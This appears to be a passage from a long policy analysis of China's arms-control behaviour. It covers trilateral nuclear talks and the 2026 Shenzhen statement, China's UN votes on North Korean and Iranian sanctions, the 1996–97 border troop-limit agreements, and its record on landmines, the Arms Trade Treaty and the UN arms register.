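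Washington plans for the higher number. Wu says American strategists are discussing whether to deploy more warheads to target the new Chinese silos. The government is also developing the Golden Dome missile defense system. Both would make China's force less secure. But Beijing might fear that an official figure would encourage the same plans, especially if it were higher than the American estimate. Rust thinks more detailed disclosure in the white paper "was never likely".

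### What a three-way limit would count

An agreement among China, Russia and the United States would need a rule for how many warheads each may have, and the gap between the arsenals makes every simple rule awkward. Under a freeze, the United States would keep six usable warheads for each Chinese one, and Russia would keep seven. Under an equal ceiling of 1,000, China could add 380 warheads, while the United States would have to give up 2,700 and Russia 3,400. Neither Washington nor Moscow has proposed cuts like that.

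The effect of a limit on China would also depend on what it counts. The last treaty between Washington and Moscow, which expired in February 2026, capped deployed strategic warheads. A similar cap would cover at most a few dozen Chinese warheads and leave out the rest. A cap on China's whole stockpile would require counting warheads in storage, which satellites can't see and China most wants to hide. A cap on launchers would be easier to check from space, but China already leads in silos and other land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles.

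In December 2026, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association proposed a way around this in Arms Control Today. All five nuclear-weapon states would freeze the size of their forces, particularly long-range missiles and bombers, and promise not to add warheads to the missiles they have. Meanwhile, Washington and Moscow would negotiate on their own much larger arsenals. China would accept a temporary freeze at a disadvantage in return for American and Russian talks that might fail. But it could still keep much of its stockpile secret, because other countries can count missiles and bombers without entering the warhead stores.

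### Empty chairs and interrupted talks

The Trump administration first tried to embarrass China into joining the talks. When American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna in 2020, the Americans put Chinese flags in front of empty chairs and published a photograph, although China had not agreed to come. Wu writes that efforts to shame China into negotiating that year "went nowhere", and quotes several American diplomats who argued at the time that Beijing had to be "persuaded to join" rather than bullied with "diplomatic stunts".

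The previous year, the Pentagon had also stopped supporting a series of dialogues that officials and officers from both countries attended unofficially alongside scholars, citing the lack of progress in official talks. Wu thinks the decision was a mistake, because the meetings let officers from China's missile force observe foreign nuclear discussions and gain the confidence they would need for official negotiations.

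American and Chinese officials resumed talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China suspended them in 2024 because the United States was selling arms to Taiwan, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China had also linked arms control to Taiwan after the F-16 sale of 1992. The United States did something similar when it broke off its nuclear dialogue with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine.

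The suspension suggests that Beijing did not value the 2023 talks very highly. It gave up a channel for reducing the risk of nuclear war, which might have benefited China as much as the United States, to protest an arms sale it had little hope of preventing. That choice would make sense if Beijing saw the talks mainly as a favor to Washington.

In November 2025 the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that asking China to join disarmament negotiations at this stage was "unfair, unreasonable, and unfeasible", according to CCTV+'s *China rejects US call for joining nuclear disarmament negotiations* (2025). After the American treaty with Russia expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new kind of arms control that would include China. The White House said that Trump argued for three-way negotiations when he met Xi Jinping on 24 September 2026, but the Chinese account of the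 meeting didn't mention this.

Trump then said that the United States was consulting with China and Russia about "denuclearization". Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry, responded on 16 October, the anniversary of China's first nuclear test. She said that China's forces were not on the same scale as those of the United States and Russia, and that expecting China to join "so-called" disarmament talks at the present stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible. She also said that the United States had to act first because of its huge arsenal. She didn't say what would have to change for the present stage to end.

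Beijing did take part in some talks. In 2026, American and Chinese officials met quietly alongside meetings of the five nuclear-weapon states. According to State Department officials, these mid-level talks covered the size of China's forces and the alleged nuclear test.

### The Shenzhen statement

Five weeks after Mao's refusal, on 19 November 2026, Xi hosted Trump and Vladimir Putin for a meeting of about 80 minutes in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They released a four-point declaration, and its last point, two sentences long in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), was about nuclear weapons. The leaders reaffirmed that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should ever fight one, and said that the three countries would "conduct a dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

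They set no limits on weapons. They also gave no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply. (The US Treasury secretary described the Trump-Xi understanding on military AI the next day.)

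Xi's remarks may matter more than the declaration. Meduza's *Xi Jinping calls for total elimination of nuclear weapons at meeting* (2026) reports that he called nuclear weapons a "Sword of Damocles" over humanity and said that the world should completely prohibit and eliminate them. Chinese leaders have been saying this since the 1960s. But Arms Control Today noted that the text Xinhua released left out the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China takes part in arms control.

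A host might leave out such a demand to be polite. Mao had stated it a month earlier, and Beijing has not withdrawn it. Trump's own account suggests that China still makes it in private. He told Fox News that morning that he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons, and that the Chinese asked in reply whether he would reduce his by 2,000.

If Trump reported this accurately and meant usable warheads, the United States would still have 1,700, nearly three times as many as China. That would be a much smaller demand than equality, and the two sides could bargain over the number. Trump called such a cut "a hard thing". His remark is casual and Beijing hasn't confirmed it, so it is weak evidence of a Chinese offer, but it fits slightly better with Xi's silence about prior cuts than with the Foreign Ministry's flat refusal in October.

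Kimball thinks the Shenzhen meeting was a missed opportunity. In Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he points out that the same three governments, along with France and Britain, had already reaffirmed in January 2022 that nobody could win a nuclear war. They had also expressed a wish for progress on disarmament, which the leaders in Shenzhen did not. The five have held regular talks on nuclear issues since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

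He is right that the text is weaker than the earlier one, but in the Shenzhen statement China's president endorsed a three-way dialogue on nuclear weapons, after Beijing had rejected three-way talks for seven years. The dialogue is about risk and doesn't oblige China to discuss how many warheads it has, so Beijing could join without giving up its position on limits.

### Notices and a glossary

China has taken some small steps to reduce the danger of misjudgment. It has an agreement with Russia that the two countries will notify each other before launching ballistic missiles. Without notice, a country that detects a test launch has only minutes to work out whether it is under attack. After suspending its talks with Washington, China also notified the United States and some other countries before firing an unarmed intercontinental missile into the Pacific.

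China also led the five nuclear-weapon states' work on a glossary of nuclear terms. The glossary doesn't restrict anyone's weapons or reveal where they are, but it is useful because negotiators from different countries use terms such as "strategic stability" to mean different things, and a treaty could fail as a result.

China gives up very little by taking these steps. Notice of a test launch reveals only the timing and rough direction of an event that other governments would detect anyway. But the steps show that China can carry out a confidence-building measure when it chooses to, and is willing to do so with a country whose arsenal is seven times the size of its own.

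### Small numbers or distrust

Chinese officials say they refuse limits because China's arsenal is smaller than the American one. They argue that a cap now would lock in this inferiority while the United States improved its missile defenses and its ability to find Chinese missiles. They are right that China has fewer warheads, but the argument seems less convincing for launchers. They also don't explain why China, which has more warheads than France and Britain combined, should remain as free of limits as a very small nuclear power.

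Clarke suggests that Beijing may consider arms control with Washington only once it has at least reached parity. China's arsenal grew by an average of 34 warheads a year from 2015 to 2025, and at that pace it would need about 90 years to match today's usable American stockpile. Even at 95 a year, the fast end of what the American forecast implies, it would need 32 years. If Beijing wants only a force that it is confident would survive an attack, it could be ready to consider arms control much sooner, but it has never said how large that force would be.

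Wu gives more weight to history and to China's distrust of arms control itself. The United States threatened China with nuclear weapons during the Korean War and two crises over Taiwan in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union did so in 1969. The superpowers then tried to ban nuclear testing after conducting many tests themselves. By 1996 the United States had conducted 1,050 tests, more than twenty times as many as China. In Wu's view, Beijing came to see arms control as a tool that stronger countries use to hold China back, so it puts building up its own forces ahead of reassuring its rivals.

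Measures that don't limit weapons can help separate the two explanations. Hotlines, launch notices and regular talks on nuclear strategy would leave China free to build as many warheads as it liked, so its small numbers give it little reason to refuse them. But China has been reluctant about these too. Its government argues in the white paper that the nuclear-weapon states differ so much that no risk-reduction measure could apply to all of them. This supports Wu's explanation.

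China has an agreement with Russia to exchange launch notices, even though Russia has far more warheads and once threatened China with them. Neither China's smaller arsenal nor a general dislike of arms control explains the agreement very well. Much of China's distrust seems to be directed at Washington, and the 2024 suspension over Taiwan also suggests this.

Wu also criticizes his own government, arguing that China needs to stop seeing arms control mainly as a means of restraining China and learn to value mutual reassurance. But he thinks Chinese strategists are unlikely to do so until they believe their forces can survive a first strike. He therefore wants the United States to accept mutual vulnerability and show restraint in its weapons and missile defenses. An American president would struggle to win support for this at home, because it means leaving American cities open to Chinese retaliation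 in the hope that Beijing would then become more cooperative.

A launch-notice agreement between China and the United States would require much less of both countries. It would need no warhead count or inspectors, and China's existing agreement with Russia could serve as a model. If the dialogue announced in Shenzhen can't produce even that, China's smaller arsenal won't be a good reason for the failure.

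## China and the North Korean and Iranian nuclear programs

Limits on the North Korean and Iranian nuclear programs don't restrict China's own weapons, so its smaller arsenal doesn't explain its choices about them. China is the main trading partner of both countries and can veto UN sanctions on either. From 2006 to 2017 it voted for every round of sanctions the Security Council imposed on them over their nuclear programs. In 2022 it vetoed new sanctions on North Korea, and in September 2026 it vetoed a panel that would have monitored the existing sanctions on Iran.

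### The six-party talks

North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. The Bush administration didn't want to negotiate with it one on one, so in August China brought both governments to Beijing, along with Japan, Russia and South Korea. China chaired these six-party talks and drafted much of the joint statement of September 2005, their main result. In it, North Korea committed to abandoning its nuclear weapons and returning to the NPT and IAEA safeguards, and the other countries offered energy aid and better relations.

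North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006, though China had publicly urged it not to. Five days later, China voted for the first UN sanctions over its nuclear program. The talks then resumed and made some progress. In 2007 North Korea shut down its plutonium reactor at Yongbyon in exchange for fuel oil and let inspectors back in, and in 2008 it blew up the reactor's cooling tower. But that December it refused to agree in writing that inspectors could take samples, which might have revealed how much plutonium it had really made. It quit the talks in April 2009 and tested again in May.

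China could get North Korea to negotiate, but it either couldn't or wouldn't make North Korea accept verification. China supplied most of North Korea's oil, and it never publicly threatened to cut off the supply over the dispute about nuclear sampling.

### Coal, oil and barges

Between March 2016 and December 2017 the Council passed six more sanctions resolutions on North Korea, and China voted for all of them. Together the resolutions banned exports of coal, iron ore, seafood and textiles, which had earned the country most of its foreign currency. The bans reduced this income, and Chinese customs recorded an almost 90 percent fall in imports from North Korea in 2018.

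The Council restricted crude oil less severely, capping deliveries at 4 million barrels a year. Outside estimates put the flow through China's pipeline to North Korea at about 520,000 tons a year, or 3.8 million barrels at 7.3 barrels to the ton, so the cap roughly froze deliveries at the level China was already sending. Beijing agreed to reduce North Korea's income but not to cut off its crude oil, the step most likely to bring down its government.

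Most evidence on enforcement comes from a UN panel of experts that investigated violations and reported to the Security Council. Smugglers avoided customs by moving cargo between ships at sea, often with the ships' tracking transponders switched off. In 2020 the panel reported one member state's estimate that North Korea had exported 3.7 million tons of coal in the first eight months of 2019, with about 2.8 million tons transferred from North Korean ships to Chinese barges.

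At that pace North Korea would have exported about 5.5 million tons in the year, roughly a quarter of the 22.5 million tons China bought openly in 2016. The ban cut the trade a good deal, but a lot of coal still got through close to China's coast, where its coast guard could have intervened. Beijing maintained that it was carrying out the sanctions in full. In 2018, China and Russia held up an American request that the UN declare that North Korea had exceeded the separate cap on refined oil and halt further deliveries.

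### From yes to no on North Korea

In the last resolution of 2017, the Council promised to cut North Korea's oil further if it launched another intercontinental missile. North Korea did so in March 2022. That May the United States proposed a resolution to lower the cap on crude to 3 million barrels and the cap on refined products from 500,000 barrels to 375,000. Thirteen members voted for it, but China and Russia vetoed it.

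China argued that more sanctions would hurt ordinary people and wouldn't bring North Korea back to talks. It also complained that Washington had given North Korea nothing for pausing its long-range missile and nuclear tests from 2018. These objections have some merit, and China and Russia had proposed easing the sanctions in 2019 and 2021. But China had voted for the 2017 promise and then blocked the Council from keeping it.

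In March 2024 Russia, which by then was getting ammunition from North Korea, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on the country. China abstained. The sanctions remained in force, but the UN lost its investigators, and eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team outside the UN.

Beijing has also stopped naming the denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula as a goal. Its 2017 white paper on Asia-Pacific security committed China to that goal. The 2025 white paper from China's State Council Information Office refers to the "Iranian nuclear issue" but only to the "Korean Peninsula issue", and its paragraph on Korea calls for peace, stability and dialogue without mentioning denuclearization.

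After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the US government's broadcaster, VOA (2026), reported that he and Xi had "confirmed their shared goal to denuclearize North Korea". According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, Chinese statements affirmed neither this goal nor the American claim that both leaders agreed Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon. China may still want North Korea to denuclearize and not want to offend Pyongyang by saying so, but it now avoids repeating a position it held publicly for decades.

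### Redesigning the Arak reactor

In February 2006, China voted at the IAEA to report Iran to the Security Council, and between 2006 and 2010 it voted for four rounds of sanctions. It then took part in negotiating the 2015 Iran deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, under which Iran accepted monitoring and limits on its nuclear program in exchange for sanctions relief.

China's most concrete job was helping to redesign the unfinished reactor at Arak, through a working group it led with the United States. Iran had designed the reactor to run on natural uranium at 40 megawatts. A reactor like that makes a little under a gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, so 250 days a year at full power would yield 9 or 10 kilograms, enough for about two bombs. The new design would run at no more than 20 megawatts on slightly enriched fuel, which would reduce the plutonium to around 1 kilogram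 a year, and Iran would send the spent fuel abroad. Iran removed the original core and filled it with concrete in January 2016.

China stayed on the project to redesign Iran's Arak reactor after the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, and Britain took over the American role. The United States ended its sanctions waiver for the work in 2020, and Israel bombed the reactor in June 2025.

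The deal also required China to give up its usual veto over the return of UN sanctions on Iran. Under a procedure called snapback, a party to the deal could notify the Security Council that Iran was violating it, and the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a single Western one could restore the sanctions and China couldn't stop it. China agreed to this in 2015, when it expected the deal to work.

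China also kept buying Iranian oil after American sanctions returned in 2018, and by 2026 it was taking more than 80 percent of what Iran shipped. UN sanctions had never banned those purchases. The purchases kept Iran's government solvent and made American pressure less effective, but they were also one of the few benefits Iran still got from the nuclear deal, and Iran kept observing its limits for about a year after the United States withdrew.

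### The return of sanctions in 2025

France, Germany and Britain triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. By then Israel and the United States had struck Iran's nuclear sites, and inspectors could no longer check its stock of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. By the IAEA's measure of about 42 kilograms per bomb, that is enough for ten bombs if enriched further.

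The Council voted on 19 September against keeping the sanctions lifted. A week later China and Russia proposed a six-month delay, which failed by nine votes to four. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, China's delegate said the draft was "not about picking sides" and would buy time for diplomacy. He pointed to an agreement Iran had just signed with the IAEA on resuming cooperation. Denmark objected that the draft didn't call for a return to full cooperation with inspectors, and Slovenia wanted precise conditions for any extension. Both objections were reasonable, since Iran could have let the six months pass without showing inspectors the uranium.

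The UN Secretariat says that UN sanctions on Iran resumed on 27 September. China says they didn't, because the three European governments had broken the deal and skipped its dispute procedure, and because the Council's role ended when its 2015 resolution expired that October. China has a point that the United States broke the deal first. But the snapback procedure was meant for this kind of disagreement, and China is now refusing to accept a result that it agreed in 2015 it would not be able to block.

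The practical dispute has been over monitoring. In March 2026 China and Russia declared that the Council couldn't re-establish its Iran sanctions committee or the committee's panel of experts, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*. In June they tried to stop the Council from meeting on the subject, but they lost eleven to two in a procedural vote, where the veto doesn't apply, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*.

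On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, as it had in 2006, when China voted in favor. This time China, Russia and Iran jointly called the draft resolution illegal, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Russia, China join Iran in dismissing IAEA draft resolution*, 2026). Eight days later the United States proposed extending the panel for a year. Eleven members voted in favor, but China and Russia vetoed the proposal.

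The American delegate, Jennifer Locetta, said Russia and China meant their vetoes "to stifle reporting that implicates their own activities" (Newsday, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). She has an interest in saying so, but the motive is plausible because any competent panel would have investigated the rocket fuel ingredients and drone parts arriving from China.

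China's deputy UN ambassador, Sun Lei, explained the veto to the General Assembly on 1 October. According to China Daily's *China explains veto on Iran sanctions panel at UN General Assembly* (2026), Sun repeated the legal argument and said that China had "no selfish interests" in the matter and that Iran should "fulfill its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons". So China still endorses the limit on Iran while opposing the UN's means of enforcing it. The Council took up the IAEA's referral in late October over Chinese and Russian objections.

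### During the war

China condemned the American and Israeli attack on Iran of 28 February 2026, but it sent no troops and abstained when the UN Security Council condemned Iran's strikes on Gulf states. Iran then closed the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for most of the Gulf's oil. Chatham House's *The Israel–Iran ceasefire is a relief for China* (2025) had warned that threats to the strait endangered China's energy security.

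At the end of March, China and Pakistan put forward a five-point peace plan. Beijing opposed a UN proposal to authorize force to reopen the strait (Tang, Amiri and Lee 2026). The sponsors repeatedly weakened the text in the hope that China and Russia would abstain (Lederer and Amiri 2026, *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution aimed at reopening the Strait*). By 7 April the text only encouraged countries to coordinate defensive efforts, but China and Russia vetoed it. China's ambassador said that it failed to capture the conflict's "root causes". The same day, Iran accepted a Pakistani ceasefire proposal, and press reports credited China with helping to persuade it.

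China's imports of Iranian oil also fell by nearly a third in April, to 1.16 million barrels a day, according to shipping data cited by Iran International. The drop could reflect Chinese pressure on Tehran, but wartime disruption to shipping explains it just as well.

### Instability, energy or rivalry

Fear of instability explains China's behavior best in the case of North Korea. The two countries share a border of about 1,400 kilometers, and a collapse could send refugees across it and bring American troops up to it. This would explain why China banned North Korean coal but did not cut off crude oil. It would also explain the timing, because in 2017 an American attack on North Korea looked possible and sanctions were the milder alternative.

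Energy interests explain almost nothing about China's policy on North Korea, whose coal China can easily replace. They explain more about its policy on Iran. Bruegel's *What the war in Iran means for China* (2026) describes Iran as a long-standing source of discounted oil that China can do without for a while, partly because of its stockpiles. But China buys from the whole Gulf, and Neil Quilliam of Chatham House, quoted by The National (2026), thinks Beijing puts stable supplies from the region ahead of any ideological alignment with Iran. That priority explains China's push for a ceasefire, but not its veto of a mild resolution meant to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. In *Iran Crisis Puts China's UN Diplomacy to the Test*, Fung and Ghiselli (2026) attribute the veto to domestic pressure and pragmatism.

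Rivalry with Washington explains that veto more easily, since Beijing had no wish to bless an American-led naval effort during a war it blamed on the United States. If rivalry were the whole story, though, China's cooperation should have risen and fallen with the relationship. If China mainly responded to the danger, it should have cooperated most when the weapons programs were most advanced. Neither pattern holds up well:

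| Date | Nuclear danger | US-China relations | China's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | North Korea's first test | Fairly good | For sanctions |
| June 2010 | Iran enriching to 20 percent | Tense, military contacts suspended over arms for Taiwan | For sanctions |
| 2017 | North Korea's largest test and first intercontinental missiles | Mixed, with trade threats | For four rounds of sanctions |
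| May 2022 | Intercontinental launches resume | Very poor | Veto |
| March 2024 | North Korean arsenal growing | Recovering | Abstained on the panel |
| September 2026 | Iran's 60 percent uranium unaccounted for | Better, with a summit a week away | Veto |

The 2010 and 2026 votes fit least well with the idea that good relations bring cooperation. China voted to sanction Iran in 2010, a few months after a serious quarrel over Taiwan, and vetoed the panel in 2026, a week before Xi's visit to Washington. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (May 2026) concluded that Beijing wanted to extend its trade truce with the United States, but Beijing evidently didn't think a veto on Iran would endanger an extension. The nuclear danger was real in all six cases, and arguably greater in the last three.

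China's votes have tracked Russia's position. Russia voted for all the sanctions through 2017, and China has never vetoed a resolution on either program without Russia also vetoing it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it had little reason to help Washington enforce sanctions, and China could oppose them alongside Russia. In 2024 Russia's veto was enough to end the UN panel monitoring the North Korea sanctions, and China did not cast its own.

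China and Russia could produce the same pattern by acting on shared interests, without China following Russia's lead. Both countries also came to blame the United States for the failure of diplomacy after it left the Iran deal and later bombed Iran during negotiations. In 2006 and 2017, by contrast, North Korea had plainly caused the crisis, and China was angry with it.

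## Border troop limits, landmines and the Arms Trade Treaty

Under two agreements from 1996 and 1997, China and Russia each limit the troops and weapons they keep near their shared border and let the other's officers inspect them. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan are also parties. The agreements are little known, and China's 2025 white paper omits them from its list of treaties. They include numerical ceilings and inspections by foreign military officers, both of which China refuses to accept for its nuclear forces.

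### A strip 100 kilometers deep

Chinese and Soviet troops fought along this border in 1969. The two countries began negotiating over the forces there in November 1989. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia and the three Central Asian states continued the talks as one side, with China on the other.

The 1996 agreement makes it harder to prepare a surprise attack. Its text is in the UN General Assembly's *Letter dated 13 May 1996 from the representatives of China, Kazakstan, Kyrgyzstan* (1996). It covers a strip 100 kilometers deep on each side of the border, in two sectors. The eastern sector is the long Russian-Chinese border east of Mongolia, and the western sector is everything else. The main rules are:

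- By 15 December each year, the two sides exchange figures for the troops and main weapons in the strip.
- No exercise may involve more than 40,000 troops in the eastern sector, or more than 4,000 troops or 50 tanks in the western one.
- A side that temporarily brings 9,000 troops or 250 tanks into the strip must give at least 10 days' written notice.
- Within 10 kilometers of the border, neither side may station new units other than border guards.

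Suppose Russia moved 10,000 troops into the strip without notice and Chinese satellites saw them. China could demand an explanation, and Russia would have seven days to reply, or two in an emergency. If China still had doubts, it could ask again or propose a meeting. Russia could invite Chinese officers to observe, but it wouldn't have to. The duty to invite observers to exercises is also limited. It applies to exercises of 35,000 troops or more, and to those of 25,000 or more if the other side does the same. But each side may hold only one exercise of more than 25,000 troops a year in the eastern sector, and exercises in the western sector are too small to qualify.

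The 1997 agreement, signed in Moscow, went further. These are its ceilings for each side, from a translation on a Kazakh legal website, zakonpravo.kz's *The ratification of the agreement between the Republic of Kazakhstan*:

| | Eastern sector | Western sector | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops | 119,400 | 11,000 | 130,400 |
| Tanks | 3,810 | 90 | 3,900 |
| Armored vehicles | 5,670 | 220 | 5,890 |
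| Artillery | 4,510 | 30 | 4,540 |
| Tactical missile launchers | 96 | 0 | 96 |
| Combat aircraft | 290 | 0 | 290 |
| Combat helicopters | 434 | 0 | 434 |

Each side may have another 55,000 border guards. The four former Soviet states share one ceiling equal to China's. The limits nearly demilitarize the strip in the western sector but allow a large army in the eastern sector. A side may exceed its troop ceiling by up to 35 percent for as long as 90 days while it rotates personnel.

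Both sides had two years to get down to these levels. Since then, each has been allowed up to two inspections a year in each sector. The host may postpone a visit to a declared site only for reasons beyond its control. The agreement also allows inspections on request, which resemble challenge inspections, though inspectors may not enter areas around Khabarovsk and Vladivostok. It names no exempt area in China.

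The five countries do carry out the inspections. In 2017 China and a joint team from the other four countries inspected each other's border forces, according to Xinhua's *China completes border disarmament inspections with four countries* (2017). On 2 and 3 June 2026 Chinese officers visited bases in Russia's Far East, including an air defense missile unit. Shi's *Chinese military team inspects Russian bases as Putin hails ‘natural allies’* cites the Russian news agency Tass as reporting that the officers confirmed Russia's compliance. In 2025 the Russian embassy in Kyrgyzstan said that all five countries were below their limits, according to Central Asian Light's *China and 4 Neigboring Countries Reaffirm Military Trust at Border Security Meeting* (2025).

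All these assurances come from the parties, and outsiders can't check them because the parties have promised to keep the figures confidential. The arrangement's survival is a better sign that it works. The 1997 agreement was due to expire at the end of 2020 but renews automatically every five years unless one side objects, and inspections were still taking place under it in 2026, after two renewals.

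### Why China accepted limits on the border

China was in some ways the more demanding side when the talks began. The Wilson Center's *Round Two Negotiations on Working Out an Agreement About the Guiding Principles* (1990) is a Soviet table of the issues unresolved in February 1990. Moscow wanted equipment merely withdrawn from the area to count as reduced, and China wanted that clause removed. China also wanted the cuts to include military facilities, which Moscow opposed. These positions make sense if the Soviet Union had more to remove.

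China also asked for a fairly narrow zone of equal depth on each side, within about 200 kilometers of the border, while Moscow wanted the depth to depend on where the main forces stood. The final strip of 100 kilometers on each side is closer to the Chinese proposal. An equal strip restricts Russia more, because its main Far Eastern cities and much of the Trans-Siberian railway lie near the border, while China has plenty of territory behind the strip for its troops. This is probably why Russia wanted exempt areas.

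China accepted equal limits that reduced a stronger neighbor's forces. No similar deal is available on nuclear weapons. A freeze would leave the United States far ahead, and Washington has never offered to cut its arsenal to China's level.

The border limits also don't cover China's long-range nuclear missiles. The 1997 agreement covers ground troops, air forces, air-defense aviation and border guards, according to the translation on zakonpravo.kz, and the only missiles it limits are tactical ones with a range of up to 500 kilometers. It restricts where a side may keep its tanks, not how many it may own, so a commander can comply by moving a division out of the border strip. Inspectors see border garrisons, and what they learn there would do little to help an enemy find China's nuclear warheads. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the inspections reveal enough to deter cheating without tempting the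 other side to attack.

Confidentiality probably helped as well. China resists publishing numbers, but it gives Russia and its Central Asian neighbors figures that it doesn't publish. Foreign Minister Wang Yi praised the agreements as "a successful example" on the thirtieth anniversary of the first, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Sends Congratulatory Letter on the 30th Anniversary* (2026).

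The border agreements are strong evidence that China does not reject numerical limits or military inspections on principle, but much weaker evidence about what it would accept from a rival. China began the talks with a country that had threatened it with nuclear weapons twenty years earlier, but relations were already improving and have mostly been good since. It is therefore unclear whether the inspections would survive a serious dispute.

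### Mines, cluster bombs and lasers

China chooses differently when a treaty would require its whole army to give up a weapon. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately, and to all five of its additional protocols. Governments also discuss autonomous weapons under this convention. One protocol limits how armies may use mines and booby traps, and another bans lasers designed to blind people. China ratified both in November 1998, according to its Foreign Ministry. The 1996 border agreement had already barred China from injuring its neighbors' soldiers with lasers.

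China has not joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines or the 2008 convention banning cluster munitions, and neither have the United States and Russia. Both treaties require members to destroy their stocks, whereas the mines protocol lets an army keep its mines if it follows certain rules.

China says it keeps landmines because a country with long land borders needs them for self-defense. It has preferred to discuss cluster munitions within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where the large military powers take part and any of them can block a decision. China's State Council Information Office says the general aim is to balance "legitimate security needs" with humanitarian concerns.

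The argument about borders is somewhat convincing for the disputed frontier with India. It is less convincing for the frontiers with Russia and Central Asia, a large part of China's land border, because agreed ceilings limit the military forces there.

China still takes part in landmine discussions. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025) cites statements China made at mine ban treaty meetings in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and a report it filed under the mines protocol for 2016. The Chinese government says it has helped more than 40 countries with mine clearance since 1998, and that its peacekeepers have removed over 21,600 mines and other unexploded weapons. Clearing mines abroad saves lives, but it doesn't require China to give up any of its own.

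### Joining the Arms Trade Treaty

China abstained when the UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. It joined the treaty in July 2020, a year after President Trump renounced the American signature.

The Arms Trade Treaty regulates cross-border sales of conventional weapons, from pistols to warships. A government must refuse to export weapons if doing so would break a UN arms embargo, or if it knows they will be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. For other exports, it must assess the risk that the buyer will use the weapons to commit serious violations of human rights or the laws of war, and refuse if that risk is overriding. It must report once on its laws and procedures, then by 31 May each year on the previous year's exports and imports. The treaty doesn't limit the volume of sales and has no inspectors.

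Reporting under the Arms Trade Treaty is patchy. By late August 2026, only 61 percent of the 115 countries that owed a report on their 2025 trade had filed one, according to *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026), a presentation by the treaty's secretariat. Governments may also keep their reports private. The Stimson Center (2025), an American think tank, found that the private share of annual reports rose from 7 percent for 2015 to 30 percent for 2024.

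China's white paper says the country "diligently meets" its obligations under the Arms Trade Treaty but gives no export figures. That is little information from one of the five largest suppliers of major arms in 2021–25 (SIPRI, 2026).

Critics of China's accession to the Arms Trade Treaty see it as a diplomatic gesture, and the timing supports them. China used the occasion to accuse the Trump administration of bullying and unilateralism, according to The Standard's *China slams U.S. as it joins global arms trade treaty at U.N*. China's declared export policy doesn't seem to have changed. In 2007 the Foreign Ministry named three principles: exports should help the buyer defend itself, not undermine peace and stability, and not interfere in the buyer's internal affairs. The 2025 white paper repeats all three. None mentions human rights, and the third is hard to reconcile with the treaty, which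 requires exporters to judge how a government will treat its own people.

Even as a gesture, joining the Arms Trade Treaty created legal obligations for China, and other members can now hold its arms sales to them. China's two main rivals in the arms trade, the United States and Russia, are not parties to the treaty.

The reported sale of shoulder-fired missile launchers to Iran could test this. If the UN sanctions on Iran are back in force, which China disputes, they ban selling it missiles, and the sale would also violate the Arms Trade Treaty. If China delivered the launchers in 2026, it should list them in the report due by 31 May 2027. But the treaty lets governments leave out information on national security grounds, so their absence from the report would prove nothing.

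### Nine missing years in the UN Register

The UN Register of Conventional Arms shows how open China has been about its weapons sales over a longer period. The General Assembly set up the register in 1991 and asks governments to report their imports and exports each year in seven categories: tanks, armored vehicles, large artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles and their launchers. Reporting is voluntary, and the UN doesn't check the figures.

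China took part in the arms register from the beginning. In 1996 the United States began listing its arms deliveries to Taiwan, and China protested each time. China stopped taking part over the list for 1997, which included 60 F-16 fighters. The sale of F-16s had also led China to walk out of the Middle East arms control talks in 1992. In *China pulls out of Arms Register over Taiwan*, Deen (1998) reports that Li Changhe, a Chinese diplomat, argued that the register should record only sales between sovereign states and that Taiwan is a province of China.

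China announced its withdrawal in November 1998. According to Boese, it last participated in 1997, so it missed the nine reports from 1998 to 2006. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in *Foreign Ministry Spokeswoman Jiang Yu's Remarks on China's Participation* (2007) that China returned that year because "the country concerned" had stopped listing the sales.

This linkage worked. China got the change it asked for and then kept its side of the bargain. Washington gave up little, because its sales to Taiwan were public anyway. Other governments lost less information than one would expect from nine missing reports, because countries that bought Chinese weapons could still report the purchases.

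The episode does show that China considered even a voluntary list of exports less important than a dispute over how the list described Taiwan. Weeks after China's return, the state newspaper China Daily argued in *China to increase military transparency* (2007) that participation in military transparency was "not unconditional" and must not come at the expense of sovereignty. China acted similarly in 2024, when it suspended nuclear talks with Washington over Taiwan.

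In the late 1990s, the Acronym Institute named China, Russia and India as the main obstacles to getting all countries to report the type of weapon sold as well as the number. Without the type, readers of the register can't tell whether a country exported obsolete tanks or modern ones.

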